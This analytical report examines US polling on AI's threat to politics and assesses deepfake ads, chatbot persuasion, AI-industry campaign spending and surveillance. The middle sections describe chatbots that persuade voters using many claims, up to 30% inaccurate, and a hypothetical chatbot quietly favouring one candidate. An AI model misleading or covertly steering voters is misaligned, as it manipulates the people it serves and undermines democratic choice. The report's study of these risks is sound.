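Pew's August 2026 report describes job loss as one of the top reasons for Americans' concern about AI, but that finding comes from Pew's 2021 survey, carried out before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2026 Pew asked what AI would do to the number of jobs, not why people were concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% in that survey expected fewer jobs, as did 79% in a Gallup poll. Neither figure shows whether people worry more about jobs than about politics.

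### Is Chapman's order typical?

| Poll | Format | Politics | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, April 2026 | Separate ratings of fear | First of five AI fears (51.9%) | Below politics and the economy (at most 47.3%) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Separate ratings of concern | First of four reported (77%) | Second (71%) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–July 2026 | Separate ratings of expected impact | No direct item; news accuracy 51% negative | Third of 13 areas, over two waves (58% negative) |
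| Fox News, April 2026 | Separate ratings of whether AI helps or hurts | Not reported | Second, behind privacy (56% "hurts") |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Different question for each subject | Cannot be ranked | Cannot be ranked (70% expect fewer) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Choice between two sources of danger | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Separate ratings of government priorities | Not reported | Roughly level with human control at the top (about 80%) |
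| JL Partners, December 2025–February 2026 | Choice of top three | Political bias last of seven reported (18%) | Not reported |
| Change Research, February 2026 | Open question | Partly covered by misinformation, in second place | First (about 20%) |
| Pew, 2021 | Reasons for concern | Not reported | One of the top reasons |

Only the first two polls in the table asked people to rate a broad political harm and job losses on the same scale, and politics ranked ahead of jobs in both. This is some evidence that Chapman's result was not a fluke, but two polls are too few to call the order typical. The economy also ranked above jobs in Chapman's survey, which looks less typical because Annenberg and Fox both found the reverse.

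The format cannot explain all of these differences. Reuters/Ipsos and Annenberg both had people rate each item separately, yet jobs ranked below the political item in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and above the closest substitutes for that item in Annenberg's. The wording probably matters more here, because Reuters/Ipsos asked whether people were concerned about a political disaster, while Annenberg named areas of life in neutral terms and asked what would happen to them.

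Levels of concern can also differ greatly within a single poll, depending on which political harm is named. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects poll results*, 63% of people were very concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 46% about its effects on political polarisation, and 43% about its effects on elections. The question was about technology in general, not AI, but everyone used the same scale. The 20-point difference between misinformation and elections is more than three times the gap between politics and jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

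The open format probably helps explain why jobs ranked so high in Change Research's question, but that question also had a different subject from Chapman's. To separate the two influences, a pollster could show a sample the same list of AI dangers, then ask a random half to rate each danger and the other half to choose the worst. If politics led in the first half and jobs in the second, the format would be the reason.

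## What harm to politics might people have in mind, and how real is it?

Chapman did not ask respondents what harm they pictured when they rated the politics item, and "political process" is vague enough to cover many. Four likely ones are fake images and recordings of politicians, chatbots that persuade or misinform voters, political spending by AI companies, and government use of AI to watch or control people. There is good evidence that US campaigns now use AI fakes and that chatbots can change opinions in experiments, but so far there is little sign that either has decided an election.

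Respondents answered in April 2026, so they could have been thinking of the 2024 presidential election or of chatbot experiments that made the news in December 2025, but not of the AI-made advertising in that autumn's midterm campaign. Later events can still help show whether their fear was justified.

In Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026), conducted the month before, about 1,000 adults ranked who was most responsible for harmful political content generated by AI. In each age group over 30, the largest share (43% to 46%) put the person who generated the content first. Among adults under 30, 46% put the company that developed the AI first. Only 10% to 15% of any age group chose the AI system itself. Most people therefore seem to picture a human or a company behind the harm, at least when the harm is a piece of content.

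Another possible harm, beyond the four above, is AI bots answering the surveys that inform government policy and business decisions. When Verasight asked about this, between 72% and 87% of each age group were very or somewhat concerned. Probably few of Chapman's respondents had this in mind, but it would harm the political process because officials would be responding to opinions that nobody holds.

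### Fake images, audio and video of politicians

A campaign could use AI to make a fake video of its opponent saying something offensive, and a few of the viewers who believe it might change their vote or stay at home. Fakes can also damage politics when nobody believes them, because once voters know that convincing fakes exist, they have less reason to trust any recording, and a politician caught on a genuine one can claim it was made with AI. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about both effects.

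The closest polls measure support for rules or general concern, not fear of fakes. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 83% supported either banning AI-generated material in political advertisements or requiring labels on it, and YouGov's found that 63% were very concerned about technology's effects on misinformation.

Many people expected the damage to come in 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 presidential race "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and experts warned that fakes could flood the campaign. In one notorious case that January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, which Biden still won easily.

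Campaigns paid for hardly any AI-generated ads in 2024, so the lack of an obvious effect that year is poor evidence that such ads do no harm. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the midterm total was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent about $62,000 or less on these ads in 2024.

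The 2026 counts rose quickly:

| Count published or ending | AI-made ads | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | At least 164 | At least $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| 12 November (after the election) | Not given | $187 million |

The first row comes from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), which counts ads that AI tools generated or enhanced. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the project's October figures, and the last row comes from Deck. Some of the growth may come from older ads that the trackers found late. Still, the trackers added well over half of the final total more than four months after Chapman's respondents answered.

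Solender describes several of the ads. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon and calling God non-binary. In Georgia, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans ran ads showing Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, without disclosing that it had used AI. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.) Ossoff called the practice a slippery slope towards "the destruction of truth in political debate".

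The ads vary in how likely they are to deceive anyone. In one New York ad, the Tooth Fairy complains that she can't afford to do her job in Governor Kathy Hochul's state, and no adult will mistake that for news. A Michigan ad is more worrying because it placed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photograph with a podcaster and four women in niqabs. The super PAC behind it disclosed the use of AI in writing and aloud, and defended the ad as grounded in El-Sayed's public statements and documented reporting. But a viewer who is only half watching might remember the photo without the disclosure.

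Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The law often did not require one. Solender counts four states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and another 27 that require some form of disclosure, which leaves 19 with neither rule. No federal law deals specifically with AI-generated political ads. The people who told Quinnipiac in March that they wanted a ban or a label got neither for most of these ads in the autumn.

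So this harm, or at least the attempt at it, is real, but there are good reasons to think its effect on votes was small. Total advertising for the cycle had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3% of the money. The political scientists Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a realistic estimate is that political advertising of any kind shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. AI-made ads would have to be far more persuasive than ordinary ones to have a large total effect. Less than two weeks before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was "yet to be seen".

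Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, call the phenomenon "weird", and many of the examples fit that description. Weird ads may be easier to recognise as fakes, but they may also attract more attention than conventional ads that cost the same.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the ads. First, the spending totals leave out fakes that people share without paying to promote them, which may include the more deceptive ones. Second, 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's figures. A tactic's effects on the result tend to cancel out when both parties use it equally, but with such a large imbalance, even a small effect mostly benefits one side.

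AI can also fabricate whole news stories. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This is an alarming demonstration of what AI can do, but 100 stories spread across such outlets would be unlikely to sway a national electorate. However, the case is public only because OpenAI caught the operatives, and nobody knows how many operations have gone undetected.

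### Chatbots that persuade or misinform voters

A campaign or a foreign government could use chatbots to argue with voters one at a time, by text message or on social media. Ordinary chatbots could also do harm if people ask them about politics and get false or slanted answers.

Verasight asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterms. Majorities of every age group were not very or not at all comfortable, from 53% of those aged 30 to 49 to 78% of those aged 65 and over. Discomfort is not quite the same as fear, because someone could feel that citizens should choose a candidate themselves without expecting a chatbot to mislead them.

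The best evidence on persuasion comes from two large sets of experiments published in December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* paper, reports on experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

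A common fear is that AI will study each voter and tailor its message to that person's weaknesses. The experiments give little support to this fear. Giving the models personal information about participants added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect. In a smaller US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

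The models persuaded people with information. Those told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. The models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have been what persuaded people. David Rand, who co-wrote both December papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", and telling one model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect.

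Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasive chatbots can be built cheaply. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. A group with modest resources could do the same, and the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop it.

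*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues, dealt with candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the shift was almost four points, according to *Studies* (2025), an AFP report in The Star.

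The effects were larger in similar experiments the team ran with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland around those countries' 2025 elections. Opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, and roughly one in ten respondents changed how they said they would vote if the election were held that day. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effects again reached double digits. This is likely because nearly every American had a settled opinion of Trump by late 2024, while few had one on psychedelics. If so, chatbots could matter most in contests that voters know little about, such as local races and ballot measures.

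These chatbots also made mistakes, despite instructions to stick to facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In four experiments, 6,923 participants in the UK had text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had paid time to prepare. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

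| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the coached debaters drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

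Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This result gives people a reason to doubt that they can spot a dishonest chatbot, though many presumably trust themselves to do so.

Evidence on whether everyday chatbots misinform people about elections is more reassuring. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on false claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently disputed these claims, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fakes themselves. This matters because 22% to 26% of each age group in Verasight's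 poll used chatbots to fact-check things they had seen or heard about politics. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a fake photo of a candidate is real could become more confident that it is.

### Why an experimental shift may not reach an election

The experiments measured how far people moved on a scale, not how they voted, so a 10-point shift can't be compared directly with the much smaller margins that decide elections. For example, on a scale from 0 (complete support for Trump) to 100 (complete support for Harris), someone who moves from 20 to 24 has shifted by four points but will still vote for Trump.

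The participants had also agreed to take part, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. But participants may have been more willing to talk than this suggests. In the 2025 UK experiments, they stayed for seven turns on average, though they could have stopped after two and still been paid.

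Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. A voter who talks to one party's chatbot may then see the other party's advertisements for the rest of the week.

The effects on people's opinions also fade. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with one model remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the same statements again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), though it is remarkable that one text conversation had any measurable effect so much later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

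A simple calculation shows how these limits combine:

average shift among all voters = share of voters who take part × shift per person × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose that a campaign persuades one voter in 20 to talk with its chatbot a month before an election. Each moves by 3 points, as in the US experiment, and a third of that lasts until polling day. The average shift among all voters is

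0.05 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.05 points

That would matter only in an almost tied race, and if the other campaign did the same, the two effects would largely cancel out.

Now suppose that a general-purpose chatbot favours one candidate in its answers, and that 45% of voters ask it about politics often enough to keep the whole 3-point shift until they vote. The result is

0.45 × 3 × 1 = 1.35 points

or 27 times as much. The chatbot is no more persuasive in the second case. It just reaches more people, more often. The 45% is not far-fetched, because between 35% and 53% of each age group in Verasight's poll said they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, though many of them may do so only occasionally. The bias and the lasting 3-point shift are assumptions, and the Brennan Center's tests found the chatbots resisting false claims about elections.

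Researchers who disagree about the danger largely disagree about which of these cases is more realistic. Vargiu and Nai think that conversation could make AI systems much more influential than conventional campaign media, and want limits on their use for political outreach. Rand told Scientific American that the US presidential experiment found "not a huge effect", though one substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. They also warn that influence could pass to AI companies, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

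The calculation makes that warning easier to understand, because a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot, while a company with a popular chatbot already has voters using it.

### Political spending by AI companies and their backers

AI companies and their investors can also influence politics in a traditional way, by paying for advertising that helps friendly candidates win. Those candidates could then oppose rules that the companies dislike. The spending might affect policy even if the advertising changes few votes. If a group spends $5 million against one legislator who proposed strict AI rules, nine others may quietly drop similar plans, and the election results in their districts would show nothing unusual.

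Many Americans seem to worry about something like this, judging by Navigator Research's poll on AI companies' influence over lawmakers and the CBS News poll in which 78% thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. Support for regulation may help explain why. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adult citizens, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% thought it had done too much. If companies' money were preventing regulation, it would be blocking something that majorities in both parties want. But legislatures fail to pass popular laws for many other reasons, so the lack of regulation does not show that money is the cause.

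The AI industry's money reached the 2026 campaign. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat of more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against midterm candidates. A super PAC called Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Utah, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", the political movement around Trump. In Texas, another of the ads praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

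The same industry paid for ads both for and against MAGA, probably because each ad used whatever would appeal to local voters while the funders cared about something else. A voter in Utah who liked the McAdams ad had no obvious way to tell from its message that AI money had paid for it, or what the donors hoped to get. This kind of harm would not require false statements or AI-generated images.

The $187 million spent on AI-made ads covers ads from anyone who used AI to make them, and most came from Republican-affiliated groups. It is different from the AI industry's spending, which may include ads made without AI.

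One reason to think this spending does little harm is the evidence, already discussed, that political advertising shifts few votes. The industry's ads also compete with many others. Spending of $100 million, for example, would be less than 1.5% of the $7 billion that all advertisers had spent by late October. Supporting candidates of both parties may also limit the industry's effect on which party wins.

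But the share of national spending may understate the money's influence. Two million dollars would be a small part of the spending in a large state's Senate race, but it could be more than all the candidates together spend in a primary for a safe House seat, where the winner is almost certain to enter Congress. And the main worry is about what politicians do after the election. Measuring the money's effect on that would require comparing legislators' votes on AI bills with the money spent for or against those legislators, then working out whether it changed their positions or went to people who already held them.

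Pfaff thinks many Americans already believe that money distorts politics. In April 2026, respondents who believed this could worry about the political influence of a rich new industry without knowing about any particular super PAC.

### Government use of AI for surveillance or control

Governments have long been able to film demonstrations, but identifying everyone in the film used to take a roomful of officers many days. Facial recognition can do much of that work in minutes, and language models can then search each person's public posts for signs of opposition. People who expect this may decide not to march, join a campaign or criticise an official online, so surveillance can weaken opposition even if no one is arrested.

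The nearest measure of this worry comes from Chapman's 2026 survey, in which 48.9% of respondents feared government tracking of personal data. That item does not mention AI, and some people may have been thinking of tax or medical records. JL Partners did ask about AI, and 28% of its respondents put surveillance and monitoring among their top three concerns, though that could include monitoring by employers and shops as well as governments.

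China provides the clearest evidence that governments can use AI in this way. The authorities there use facial recognition and other AI tools to monitor the public, most intensively in the Xinjiang region. Americans who have heard about this know that the danger is real.

It is less certain how far China's example applies to the United States. China's system also depends on a large police presence, courts controlled by the ruling party, and the lack of elections that could remove its leaders. The same software might do much less damage in a country where judges can order an agency to stop and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. This argument is based on how institutions work rather than on measurements of harm. Most of Chapman's respondents feared corrupt officials, and the argument will not reassure those who think these institutions are failing.

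Surveillance is also much harder to measure than advertising. Campaigns want voters to see their ads, so trackers can collect and count them, but agencies that monitor people usually want to keep their monitoring secret. A lack of public evidence is therefore less reassuring about surveillance than about fake videos.

Officials could do harm even if they meant well. Suppose a city of one million people uses AI to look for 100 residents who are planning political violence, and the software is right 99% of the time, both about the plotters and about everyone else. It would flag 99 of the plotters, but also 1% of the other 999,900 residents, or 9,999 people. About 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. If the software treats angry posts about the government as a warning sign, many of those innocent people will have done nothing except criticise the government.

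Of the four harms, this one overlaps the most with the fear of corrupt officials, because it requires only officials who misuse AI or trust it too much, not a campaign, company or foreign power.
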